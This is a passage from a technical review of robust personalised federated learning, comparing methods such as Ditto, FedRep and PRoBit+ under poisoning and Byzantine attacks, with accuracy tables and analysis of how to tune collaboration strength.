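| FEMNIST, 20% replace the model | 36.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
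| CelebA, no attack | 91.1% | 69.2% | 91.1% |
| CelebA, 10% replace the model | 45.1% | 69.2% | 69.9% |

Ditto beat local training by 21 points on FEMNIST and 22 on CelebA, where clients did poorly alone, but by only 7 on Fashion-MNIST, where they did well. Under model replacement, the larger gains disappeared with fewer adversaries. Almost all of the gain was gone at 10% adversaries on CelebA, 20% on FEMNIST and 50% on Fashion-MNIST. The formula for ρ explains both effects, since a client with little data needs a strong pull towards the shared model to benefit from the others, and a strong pull also brings in more of a corrupted model. Ditto could fall slightly below local training because no client had the option of ρ = 0.

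The pattern doesn't hold on a smaller dataset of readings from 23 vehicles, where Ditto gained under four points and 10% model replacement still removed the gain. In predicting tags for questions on a programming website, local training was nearly twice as accurate as the shared model (31% against 16%), and Ditto's accuracy was within a point of local training's.

Results at fixed pull strengths on Fashion-MNIST show how much the kind of attack matters.

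| Attack on Fashion-MNIST | Local training | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| 80% train on random labels | 87.9% | 89.7% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| 80% send random updates | 87.9% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| 10% replace the model | 87.7% | 91.4% | 88.7% | 87.1% |
| 20% replace the model | 87.4% | 90.3% | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| 50% replace the model | 87.6% | 87.3% | 74.0% | 60.6% |

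With random labels or random updates, ρ = 1 remained the best of the three values even when 80% of the clients were adversarial. This agrees with the formula, in which independent errors barely change the best ρ. The formula's assumptions do not cover model replacement, under which the best of the three values fell to 0.1 with only 10% adversaries. With 20%, a client that kept ρ = 1 would have done worse than by training alone.

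Part of Ditto's advantage came from personalisation in general. Li and colleagues also let clients continue training the finished shared model on their own data. On FEMNIST without attack, this scored 81.5%, compared with 83.6% for Ditto with the best fixed ρ. With half the clients poisoning labels, it scored 73.4%, compared with 76.7% for Ditto. On CelebA the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other in both conditions.

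### Limiting the pull itself

Ditto pulls the personal model toward the shared one with a strength of ρ times the distance between them, so a shared model that has gone badly wrong pulls harder than a good one. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (Kundu, Wynter and colleagues, 2020) proposed Fed+, a family of methods that can limit this pull. In the main robust version, the pull grows with distance only up to a threshold δ and then stays constant. If δ is 0.1, a shared model at distance 100 pulls no harder than one at distance 0.1.

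This gives the client a guarantee that Ditto lacks. Once training has converged, the gradient of the client's own loss can't be larger than the greatest possible pull, ρδ. So if the loss has curvature of at least μ, the personal model lies within ρδ/μ of the model the client would have trained alone, whatever the adversaries send. The same limit applies when the shared model is good, so a client with very little data can't move far towards it either.

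The server combines the clients' models by looking for the shared model with the lowest total penalty, using the same limited penalty. Because this limits each client's influence, the result is close to the geometric median. Fed+ can also use a plain average or the median of each parameter.

Kundu and colleagues tested honest outliers instead of attackers. They divided handwritten digits equally among 10 or 50 clients and swapped black and white in some clients' images. In a harder version, they also added noise to two classes of digit at every client. The table gives average accuracy across all clients, including those with inverted images.

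| Test | Average | Geometric median | Median of each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, one inverted | 87.0% | 91.5% | 80.5% |
| 50 clients, ten inverted | 86.7% | 91.4% | 79.4% |
| 10 clients, one inverted, with noise | 71.9% | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| 50 clients, ten inverted, with noise | 69.4% | 76.2% | 52.3% |

The geometric median beat the plain average by about five to seven points, while the median of each parameter was well behind both. A robust rule can therefore improve personal models even without adversaries, but a poor choice of rule lowered accuracy by up to 17 points. The test provides little evidence about attackers, because the inverted clients were honest and had no reason to avoid detection.

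In 2022, Lin, Han and colleagues proposed lp-proj, which also limits how far personal models can move from the shared one. It compares the models only after projecting them into a much smaller space that all clients share, so clients exchange fewer numbers. The lp-proj-1 variant penalises absolute differences, and lp-proj-2 penalises squared ones.

### Adding robust aggregation

Since Ditto trains its shared model in the ordinary way, the server can replace the plain average with a robust rule. Li and colleagues tried clipping, which shortens any update longer than the median update, and Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours. The table gives the accuracy of each rule alone, Ditto alone and both together. Ditto uses the best fixed ρ here, chosen with validation data from the honest clients only, so its results are slightly better than they would likely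 be in a real federation.

| Test | Rule alone | Ditto alone | Both | Local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, clipping, 10% replace the model | 79.5% | 69.1% | 81.3% | 62.2% |
| FEMNIST, clipping, 15% replace the model | 6.0% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| FEMNIST, clipping, 20% replace the model | 6.1% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 62.0% |
| FEMNIST, clipping, 80% poison labels | 40.8% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 60.7% |
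| CelebA, multi-Krum, 20% replace the model | 43.0% | 68.9% | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| CelebA, multi-Krum, 80% send random updates | 61.7% | 70.8% | 88.5% | 68.1% |

Ditto with clipping was more accurate than either Ditto or clipping alone in five of the six tests. In the other, clipping lowered Ditto's accuracy by almost three points. On FEMNIST, when 10% of clients carried out model replacement attacks, clipping restored most of Ditto's gain over local training. When 20% did, the gain with clipping was only five points, compared with 21 without an attack.

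Strong heterogeneity can make a robust rule harmful. When Li and colleagues redistributed FEMNIST so that each of 100 clients had only five classes, a shared model built with the median reached 8% accuracy with no adversaries present, while one built with the plain average reached 72%. Local training reached 91.5%, and Ditto reached 94.8% using the plain average. They didn't combine Ditto with the median on these data, but keeping a personal model close to a shared model with 8% accuracy would probably have made it less accurate than local training.

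*FedAA* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared Ditto and lp-proj with a method in which the server learns how to combine updates. The server keeps the share of client models closest to the rest, and a reinforcement-learning program sets how much weight each one gets, based on the shared model's accuracy on a small test set at the server. Each client then trains the shared model further on its own data.

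Under Fall of Empires, an attack that reverses and rescales the honest average, Ditto scored 84.9%, lp-proj-1 85.7% and FedAA 86.1% on CIFAR-10 with 20% adversaries, each within two points of its accuracy without an attack. Sign flipping did far more damage because the adversaries also enlarged their reversed updates, about eightfold on average. Ditto and lp-proj-2 collapsed once more than 20% of clients were malicious. The FedAA paper attributes this to a shared model that isn't robust enough, which fits the pattern in Li and colleagues' experiments.

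He, Chen and Zhang estimate that FedAA's server needs between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples. It also needs a good guess of how many clients are honest. With 20% malicious clients, accuracy peaked at 90.3% when the server kept 80% of the models, and dropped sharply when it kept more. He, Chen and Zhang leave combining learned weights with a Ditto-style penalty to future work.

### Restricting each client to one bit per parameter

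In *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025) combined a Ditto-like penalty (ρ = 0.2) with a rule that each client sends only +1 or −1 for each parameter. In their method, PRoBit+, if the largest allowed change is *b* and the client's actual change is *x*, the client sends +1 with probability (*b* + *x*)/(2*b*).

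Suppose *b* is 0.01 and 100 honest clients all want a change of 0.004. Each sends +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise, so about 70 send +1. The server subtracts the number of −1s from the number of +1s to get 40, divides by 100 and multiplies by *b*, which recovers 0.004. If ten clients are adversarial and always send −1, about 63 clients send +1 and the estimate falls to 0.0026. Adversaries can't shift the estimate further by sending huge numbers, because the server accepts only one bit per parameter from each client. In general, adversaries with a share β of the clients can shift the expected result by at most 2β*b* per parameter. One-bit reports also make uploads 32 times smaller.

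The table gives accuracy when 10% of clients are adversarial, for PRoBit+ and a geometric median of full-precision updates. Fashion-MNIST had 100 clients with at most two classes each, and CIFAR-10 had 50 clients with six classes each. The algorithm outputs the shared model, so these figures are probably for that model, not the clients' personal ones.

| Attack | PRoBit+, Fashion-MNIST | Geometric median, Fashion-MNIST | PRoBit+, CIFAR-10 | Geometric median, CIFAR-10 |
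|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random noise | 78.2% | 85.3% | 57.7% | 63.1% |
| Sign flipping, enlarged fivefold | 66.3% | 85.1% | 51.1% | 64.2% |
| Colluding adversaries cancel the total update | 42.0% | 76.1% | 49.0% | 64.0% |
| Copies of one honest client's update | 67.7% | 79.9% | 56.7% | 63.9% |

As in the formula of Li and colleagues, independent errors did much less damage than coordinated ones. On Fashion-MNIST, PRoBit+ scored 78% when adversaries sent unrelated noise and 42% when they worked together. The one-bit limit also matters, since the same noise reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 10%. With a standard deviation of 10, noise from ten clients among 100 would typically move the plain average of each parameter by about 0.3, 30 times the largest change PRoBit+ allows.

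The geometric median was more accurate than PRoBit+ in all eight comparisons, but required 32 times as much upload. With larger shares of adversaries, PRoBit+ was more accurate in one case, when the adversaries copied an honest client on Fashion-MNIST and made up more than 30% of the clients.

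## Does it help to share only part of the model, or to join only similar clients?

Ditto and the mixed objective of Allouah and colleagues apply to the whole model and draw on all clients. A client can limit its exposure by sharing only some of its parameters, or by working only with clients that resemble it. Both approaches can remove most of the accuracy loss from heterogeneity, but adversaries can still corrupt whatever the clients share.

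### One representation and many heads

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The early layers, called the representation, turn an image into a short list of numbers, called features. The last layer, called the head, turns the features into a score for each class. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, proposed that clients train one representation together while each keeps its own head. Their method, FedRep, has four steps in each round:

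1. The server sends the current representation to a sample of clients.
2. Each client holds the representation fixed and trains its own head on its own data, usually for many steps.
3. The client then holds the new head fixed and updates the representation.
4. The client sends back only the representation, and the server averages what it receives.

A head that turns 64 features into ten scores has only 640 weights, so a client can fit it with few examples, while the much larger representation is trained on every client's data. For a linear version of the problem with *d* inputs, *n* clients and a fixed number of features, Collins and colleagues proved that the number of examples each client needs grows as *d*/*n* + log *n*. For a client working alone, it grows as *d*.

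The table gives their results without adversaries. Clients had equal amounts of data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Data | Examples per client | Local training | Federated averaging | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes per client | 500 | 89.8% | 42.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes per client | 500 | 70.7% | 51.8% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes per client | 50 | 78.3% | 44.3% | 83.3% |
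| CIFAR-100, 20 classes per client | 500 | 41.3% | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| FEMNIST, 3 classes per client | 148 on average | 60.9% | 51.6% | 78.6% |

Clients with 500 images and only two classes did better training alone than with FedRep. When clients had 50 images, FedRep led by five points, and when they had 20 classes, it led by 15 points.

### Why clients fit the head first

Suppose two hospitals predict an outcome from two uncorrelated readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1. Each extra point of the score $x_1 + x_2$ adds 1 to the outcome at hospital A and 3 at hospital B. The model computes the feature $x_1 + b x_2$, which has one shared parameter, *b*, and a head multiplies this feature by a number. The true value of *b* is 1. The table gives each hospital's gradient for *b* when the two share a head and when each has fitted its own.

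| Current *b* | A, shared head of 2 | B, shared head of 2 | A, own head | B, own head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | −5.6 | −0.27 | −2.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | −4.8 | −0.12 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

With a shared head, the two hospitals push *b* in opposite directions even when it is already correct. This disagreement never goes away, which makes an adversary's updates harder to tell from honest ones. When each hospital has its own head, both push *b* upwards, and both gradients shrink to zero as *b* approaches 1.

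This happens because the gradient for the representation is proportional to the errors that the client's model still makes. Once the head fits the client's data, the remaining errors come from noise and from flaws in the representation, which all clients share. A hospital with a head of −1, where the same score predicts the opposite outcome, would have exactly the same gradient as hospital A in the last two columns. Personal heads can therefore handle the tenth hospital's problem, which no single model can.

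While *b* is wrong, the gradients still differ in size, by a factor of nine at *b* = 0.8. A robust rule can therefore make large errors early in training and smaller ones later.

### What the guarantee says and when it holds

Toso and colleagues combined these steps with robust aggregation of the representation updates and proved that the adversaries' effect need not last. In their analysis each client draws τ new examples for each of the two training steps in every round. After *T* rounds, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss with respect to the representation, averaged over the rounds, is at most of the order of

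$$\frac{D_0}{\sqrt T}+\kappa\left(\frac{p}{\tau(n-f)}+\frac{\max(p,r)}{\tau}\right)\sigma^2+\left(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{n-f}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $D_0$ measures how bad the starting point is, *p* is the number of shared parameters and *r* the number in each head. The noise in the outputs has variance σ², and $\sigma_g^2$ measures the noise from computing gradients on random batches.

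The first and last terms of the bound shrink with more rounds, and the middle term shrinks with more examples. The bound has no term corresponding to the lasting error of order (*f*/*n*)*G*² that a single shared model has.

Data scarcity still matters, because the part of the middle term with max(*p*, *r*) doesn't shrink when more honest clients join. It depends on each client's own sample size, since chance differences between small samples remain after the clients have fitted their heads. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Toso and colleagues, the representation has at least 300,000 parameters and each client has 500 training images. The bound is far too loose to predict accuracy there, but it indicates that adversaries do the most harm when clients have little data.

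The guarantee also needs several conditions:

- **A true common representation.** Every honest client's outputs must follow from the same features through a linear head, plus noise. Scanners that make the same tissue look different could violate this, because the difference is in the inputs and a new last layer may not correct it.
- **Varied data.** Each client's data must vary along every feature, which fails at a hospital that has never used a drug if one of the features records that drug. The honest clients' heads must also reveal the whole representation between them.
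- **A good start.** Training must begin close to the true representation and stay close to it.
- **A small κ.** The limit on κ depends on how much the honest clients' data reveal about the representation. If only one honest hospital in ten has information about some part of it, the tolerated κ can fall to about a hundredth of its value when all ten do.

Toso and colleagues don't know whether the limit on κ is necessary. In their companion paper on regression with a single shared model, larger samples could replace this limit. The proof also assumes that each client finds its best head exactly in every round.

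### The missing comparison with local training

Toso and colleagues ran their image tests with 50 honest clients and five adversaries in each round. On CIFAR-10, each client had two classes. The exam test had 20 honest schools and five adversaries. The table gives results for nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean.

| Data | Attack | One shared model | Shared representation, personal heads |
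|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mimic | 47.2% | 88.5% |
| FEMNIST | ALIE | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| FEMNIST | Mimic | 70.7% | 92.5% |
| Exam scores (squared error) | ALIE | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Exam scores (squared error) | Mimic | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Across both attacks and two aggregation rules, personal heads raised accuracy by 38 to 42 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19 to 22 points on FEMNIST. They reduced the squared error on the exam scores by 3.5% to 17.7%. With five adversaries using a mimic attack on FEMNIST, accuracy stayed near 90% even when only ten honest clients took part and a third of the updates came from adversaries.

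Neither image test includes local training as a baseline. On the exam data, the only comparisons are with the shared model and with constant predictions, such as each school's own average, which had an error of 0.88. Collins and colleagues report a comparable local baseline for CIFAR-10, because Toso and colleagues divided the images in the same way. Local training scored 89.8%, slightly more than the 88.5% that personal heads reached under attack. The two papers trained their models separately, so a difference of one point means little, but these clients had no clear reason to collaborate.

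The shared model's 47% accuracy is also below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. Heterogeneity probably explains most of that failure, since federated averaging scored only 43% in Collins and colleagues' test without adversaries. The gain of about 40 points therefore comes mainly from replacing a shared model that fit clients poorly, and it doesn't show that clients should collaborate when some others are adversarial.

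Sharing may help more on FEMNIST, where clients in Collins and colleagues' version gained nearly 18 points over local training. But that version used ten letters, with three classes per client, while Toso and colleagues kept each writer's own mix of characters, so local scores from one version don't carry over to the other.

### When the attackers are more numerous

*Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) tested larger adversarial fractions with a similar method. The attackers added random noise to the representation before sending it, and the server used either the geometric median or Krum, without mixing. The paper's main results don't include local training, so the last column gives the local-training scores that Collins and colleagues reported for the same numbers of clients and classes.

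| Data | Attackers | No attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Krum | Local training (Collins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients, 2 classes each | 20% | 87.7% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients, 5 classes each | 20% | 80.2% | 32.7% | 58.6% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 clients, 2 classes each | 10% | 80.8% | 58.2% | 75.9% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| FEMNIST, 150 clients, 3 classes each | 33% | 76.6% | 35.3% | 55.3% | 54.1% | 60.9% |

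Without an attack, sharing the representation beat local training in three of the four settings. Random noise, a crude attack, was enough to remove the benefit of collaboration. Even with the better robust rule, accuracy under attack was 2 to 10 points below local training in all four settings. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks, and the figure of 33% for FEMNIST is uncertain because a caption in the paper gives 20 attackers, not 50.

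The results also support fitting the head first. Le and Moothedath compared their method with FedPer, which trains the head and the representation at the same time. When both methods used the same robust rule under attack, training the head first did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 12.9 points. Without an attack it had no consistent advantage. Le and Moothedath attribute the difference to the number of updates, since their clients train the head for ten passes over the data and then the representation for one. Better agreement between honest updates could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

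### A backdoor in the shared part

Personal heads failed to stop the backdoor in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* because they don't filter what arrives through the shared representation. The study simulated four airline operators, each with sensor records from 50 engines. Two operators had engines with one kind of fault, and two had engines with two kinds. The model predicted how many flight cycles an engine had left and whether failure was near, and each operator had its own head for each task.

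The table gives the typical error in flight cycles when all four operators were honest (the figures for local training are approximate).

| Method | Engines with one kind of fault | Engines with two kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| Federated averaging | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| Shared representation, personal heads | 14.7 | 15.4 |

Personal heads helped the operators with two kinds of fault much more than they helped the others. The overall gain on an operator's own type of engine was probably about 1.5 cycles, from 16.5 (the average of the two columns for local training) to 15.0. The paper reports a larger gain, from 17.9 to 15.0, but the 17.9 comes from a test set that mixed both types of engine.

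One of the operators with two kinds of fault then planted the backdoor. It inserted a false low temperature reading in 30% of its training records and labelled the engine healthy in each. It aimed to make every operator's model miss an imminent failure whenever that reading appeared.

| Method under attack | Failures that the trigger hid | Typical error in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, plain average | 95% | 16.9 |
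| One shared model, Krum | 6% | 19.6 |
| Personal heads, plain average | 63% | 15.8 |
| Personal heads, Krum | 3% | 17.6 |

The errors in the first two rows come from the mixed test set, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the last two. The trigger figures are averages over five runs. For the honest operators with personal heads and a plain average, the share of hidden failures ranged from 14% to 100%. It was lower when the best round came early in training, before the backdoor had built up, but an operator couldn't rely on the best round coming early.

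Combining personal heads with Krum stopped the backdoor almost completely, but raised the error by 1.8 cycles compared with personal heads alone, to 17.6. Krum uses only one operator's update in each round, so the representation learns from much less data. Local training had an error of 16.5 cycles and would also have kept the backdoor out, so with four operators and one attacker, the honest operators were probably better off training alone.

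The defence held up in a larger federation of six operators, where it let through 4% of the triggered failures. On a harder task, with engines that flew under six kinds of operating conditions, it let through 15%. The attacker did not try to evade Krum. The paper notes that a more careful attack, which poisons only a few layers and imitates honest updates, has bypassed similar rules in other work.

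### Finding similar clients

Grouping similar clients is the other way to limit sharing. In Brännvall's test, training one model for each group did best at every sample size. However, the server has to find the groups, and adversaries can join them.

The aircraft-engine study also tested grouping, without an attack. The server grouped operators whose representation updates pointed in similar enough directions and gave each group its own representation. It put all four operators in one group in all three runs, and the error was 15.2 cycles, against 15.0 without grouping. The personal heads had already accounted for the difference between the two engine types, so the updates were similar. Grouping can help more when a personal last layer can't account for the differences between clients.

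*Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* analyses grouping when some clients are adversarial. The honest clients belong to *k* groups of equal expected size, each with its own true mean. Each honest client has a single value with variance 1 and tries to estimate its group's mean, which it can do alone with an expected squared error of 1. There are *c*/*k* times as many adversaries as honest clients, and the adversaries know all the group means.

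The proposed method works in four steps:

1. The server discards values that have too few other values nearby.
2. It joins the remaining values into groups according to their distance from one another.
3. For each group, it takes the median of a separate set of values as its estimate. It also counts the values near the group and subtracts the number it would expect from honest clients. The excess indicates how many false values the group contains.
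4. Each client combines its own value with the nearest group estimate, giving the estimate less weight if the excess is large. If no estimate is close, the client uses only its own value.

With many clients, the average error of the honest ones is at most about *c*/*k*, the ratio of adversaries to honest clients. No method can guarantee an error below $\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{k}$, or about 0.2 *c*/*k*. With ten honest clients for every adversary, the error is therefore at most about 0.1, and no method can guarantee less than about 0.02.

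The collaboration level λ would be of little use to these clients because it applies to the average of all clients, which is far from almost everyone's mean when the groups are widely separated. Under the formula for λ, each client would work nearly alone, with an error close to 1, even if no clients were adversarial. Grouping lets a client use the few others whose data are relevant.

### Why attackers pick a few groups

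An attacker can blur a group's mean by adding false values that stretch the group. Suppose a group has 100 honest members, so their values form a bell curve. The attackers add values that widen the curve by inserting a flat section at its peak. From the combined values, the server can tell only that the true mean lies somewhere along the flat section. If the attackers add ε false values for each honest one, the flat section has a length of $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon$. An honest client then has only its own value to help it locate the mean, and its worst-case error is at least

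$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2+2\pi}.$$

For small ε this grows with the square of ε, so spreading false values thinly does almost no damage. The damage per false value is greatest at ε = √(2π), or about 2.5 false values for each honest one, where the error is at least 0.5. The attackers do best by reaching that ratio in as many groups as they can and ignoring the rest.

The table applies this to 100 groups of 100 honest clients with 1,000 adversaries, who make up 9% of all clients.

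| Attackers' plan | False values per attacked group | Groups attacked | Lower limit on error in attacked groups | Lower limit on average over all honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 10 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concentrate | 250 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Concentrating the attack makes the average lower limit about 12 times as high. Almost all the damage falls on 400 of the 10,000 honest clients.

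The proposed method is easier to defeat than this limit suggests, because attackers can spoil a group's estimates with only about as many false values as the group has honest members. So 1,000 adversaries could spoil the estimates of about ten groups. The 1,000 clients in those groups would have an error of about 1, no better than working alone, while the other 9,000 would have almost none. The average error would still be about 0.1, a tenfold improvement on working alone.

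Those 1,000 clients would end up about where they started, because step 4 lets them fall back on their own data. In the aircraft-engine tests, clients that shared one model had no such fallback. With one attacker that flipped labels or reversed and enlarged its updates, Krum's error was about 19 cycles in four of five runs and about 41 in the fifth, where it had selected an honest operator whose model fitted the others' engines poorly.

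The guarantee for grouping requires group means to be at least 13.5 standard deviations of a client's own estimate apart. This distance shrinks as clients have more data. With the σ of 15 that Allouah and colleagues used in their simulations, the group means would need to be about 45 apart if each client had 20 values, and about 14 apart if each had 200. Clients with the least data, which most need partners, are therefore the hardest to group. The analysis also covers only estimates of single numbers, and it assumes a known variance and a very large number of clients.

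It also assumes groups of equal size. If sizes differed, small groups would be the easiest to attack, because the number of false values needed is proportional to the number of honest members. Attacking a group of 20 would take a fifth as many false values as attacking a group of 100. If a client has no honest partners, like the tenth hospital, any other client that appears to belong to its group may be an adversary.

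## Can a client find its best degree of collaboration without knowing the three quantities?

A client's best collaboration level λ, or pull strength ρ, depends on heterogeneity, sampling noise and the adversarial fraction, and no client observes all of these. Researchers avoid this problem in published curves by picking the best λ after seeing the results. Allouah and colleagues define "fine-tuned" personalisation as choosing λ "in retrospect". A real client has to base its choice on what it can measure, and adversaries can influence some of those measurements.

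### Estimating the quantities directly

For mean estimation, the formula for the best λ needs the client's sampling noise σ²/*m*, its distance from the honest average, the spread of the honest means and the robustness coefficient κ. A client can estimate the noise from its own values, and with 20 values the estimate is typically off by about a third. Its distance from the honest average is much harder to measure, because the error in the client's own average can be larger than that distance. In the default simulation, a typical client's true mean lies about 2 from the centre, but the client's own average misses it by about 3.4.

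The clients can estimate the spread together by subtracting the noise from the variance of their averages. That variance is 15.25 and the noise is 11.25, so the true spread is 4. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.9 with 600 honest clients, but about 5 with 20 clients, which is more than the spread.

Adversaries can also distort the estimate through the averages they report. The table assumes 600 clients, 100 of them adversarial, and a client that knows κ is 0.25. The client measures the spread of the reported averages either by their variance or by the width of their middle half, which extreme values affect less. The last column gives the bound on the client's error, without the factor 3. Local training has an error of 11.25.

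| What the 100 adversaries report | Measure of spread | Estimated spread (true value 4) | λ chosen | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest values | Either | 4 | 0.59 | 4.6 |
| Values near −10 | Variance | 60 | 0.13 | 8.7 |
| Values near −10 | Middle half | 16 | 0.33 | 5.9 |
| Exactly 10, the centre | Variance | 1.5 | 0.71 | 4.9 |
| Exactly 10, the centre | Middle half | 0 | 0.80 | 5.5 |

Adversaries do the most harm here by making honest clients look different from one another. A client then trains almost alone and loses most of the benefit of collaboration, even if its aggregation rule would have removed the false reports.

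Classifiers need other measures of heterogeneity. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) lists several, including divergences between data distributions, cosine similarity and Shapley values, which measure each client's average contribution to a joint result. They all depend on information that clients supply, so adversaries can distort them too.

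### Testing values of λ on held-out data

A client can instead train with several values of λ and keep the one that does best on examples it has set aside for validation. Adversaries can't alter these examples, and the client doesn't need to know κ or the spread. The weakness is that accuracy measured on a few examples is noisy. With 20 validation examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/20}$, or 6.7 percentage points, which is about the size of Ditto's gain over local training on Fashion-MNIST.

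A client with few validation examples can choose the wrong λ even if it tests both models on the same examples. Suppose one λ gives 90% accuracy and another gives 85%, and exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of cases. On 20 examples, the worse model scores higher 18% of the time and ties 21%. The client would need about 240 validation examples to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to 2.5 points, half the true gap. In the classification experiments of Allouah and colleagues, clients had only 16 to 256 training examples.

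Setting examples aside also makes scarcity worse, since a client with 32 examples that holds out 20 has 12 left for training. Cross-validation uses the examples more efficiently, for example by holding out each fifth of them in turn. But testing four values of λ this way takes 20 training runs per client. Clients could also pool their validation scores and choose one λ for all of them, but adversaries could report false scores, and clients that need different levels of collaboration would get the same one.

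Held-out data works much better for rejecting a badly corrupted model. In Ditto's Fashion-MNIST test, when half the clients carried out model-replacement attacks, the shared model reached 28% accuracy and local training 88%. Twenty examples are plenty to detect a 60-point gap, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because the client's own examples don't contain the attacker's trigger.

### Ditto's rule for small clients

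Li and colleagues dealt with small validation sets by giving each client very few choices. Their rule depends on the number of validation examples and whether the attack is strong. For mean estimation, each value of ρ corresponds to a collaboration level of ρ/(1 + ρ).

| Client | Strong attack | No attack, or a weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 validation examples | ρ = 0.1 (λ = 0.09) | ρ = 1 (λ = 0.5) |
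| More than 5 validation examples | Best of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 (λ = 0.05 to 0.17) | Best of 0.1, 1 and 2 (λ = 0.09 to 0.67) |

The smallest clients don't use their validation data. Li and colleagues assume that each client can tell whether the attack is strong. Their formula for the best ρ doesn't remove this assumption, because using it requires knowing the number of adversaries and the spread of their data.

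Overlooking an attack lowers accuracy more than guarding against one that isn't there. In the Fashion-MNIST results, using ρ = 0.1 without an attack lowered accuracy by less than two points compared with ρ = 1, while using ρ = 1 when 20% of clients replaced the model lowered it by seven. A client that doesn't know whether there is an attack should therefore probably choose the smaller ρ. It could also compare the shared model with a locally trained one on its validation data, since a strong attack often makes the difference in accuracy large enough to detect with a few examples. Li and colleagues leave better tuning to future work.

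### How many values are worth testing?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggest testing only the two extremes, federated averaging and local training, and keeping the better model. For honest clients, this achieves the best worst-case rate up to constant factors.

When some clients are adversarial, both no collaboration and full collaboration can miss most of the possible gain. The next table applies the mean-estimation bound to the default setting with 600 clients.

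| Adversaries | Local training | λ = 0.5 | Full collaboration | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 150 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 42.1 | 8.9 |

Trying λ = 0.5 as well as the extremes 0 and 1 gives the client nearly all of the gain with 100 or 150 adversaries. With 250, it would need a value of about 0.2. A short list such as 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 is therefore probably enough, and a longer one makes the client more likely to pick a poor value because of validation noise.

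### Learning a weight for each partner

A single λ treats all the other clients alike. Ye, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Inferred Collaboration Graphs*, proposed pFedGraph, which gives every pair of clients its own weight:

1. Each client sends the server its model and the size of its dataset.
2. The server compares every pair of models and sets the weights from their similarity and the dataset sizes.
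3. The server sends each client its own weighted average of the models.
4. The client trains its model on its own data with the help of that average.

Ye and colleagues report that pFedGraph beat 14 other methods at various levels of heterogeneity, including in tests with malicious clients. Later results are less clear. *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models for financial and coding tasks. In a federation of three financial and five coding clients, all honest, pFedGraph scored 50.0% on the financial task and 14.3% on the coding task, compared with 50.6% and 13.5% for local training. Both differences are well within the variation that the study reports.

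The weights depend on two things that adversaries can manipulate. The first is dataset size, which the server can't check. If 19 honest clients hold 500 examples each and an adversary claims 5,000, weights proportional to size would give the adversary 34% of the total. Zhang and colleagues tested false claims in their method, which charges clients for the models they receive. A client that claimed ten times its true data size kept its accuracy of 75.4%, but its financial payoff fell from 617 to zero, so the payments were the only penalty for lying.

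Model similarity is also an unreliable guide. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence for fine-tuning language models, treats very similar updates as suspicious because colluding attackers share a goal, while honest clients' updates are more dispersed. Similarity to a client's own model is harder to interpret, because an adversary can stay near the honest models, as in the ALIE attack, and Konstantin and colleagues note that models with nearly equal parameters can make quite different predictions.

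Checking that an update comes from real training wouldn't solve this. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) connect attackers who corrupt their data with attackers who send false gradients in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. The limits on what any robust method can achieve when clients differ greatly therefore apply to poisoned data too. The researchers also derive a practical attack that was very effective against classical personalised models.

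### Testing how the other models behave

In LIGHTYEAR, the method of Konstantin and colleagues, each client averages only the incoming models whose agreement score on its own validation images is at least 0.6. In round *t*, it moves its own model towards that average by a fraction $0.95^t$ of the distance, which acts as a collaboration level. This fraction is about 0.5 after 14 rounds and 0.1 after 45, regardless of the client's sample size or the number of adversaries, so the client's data affect which models it averages but not its collaboration level.

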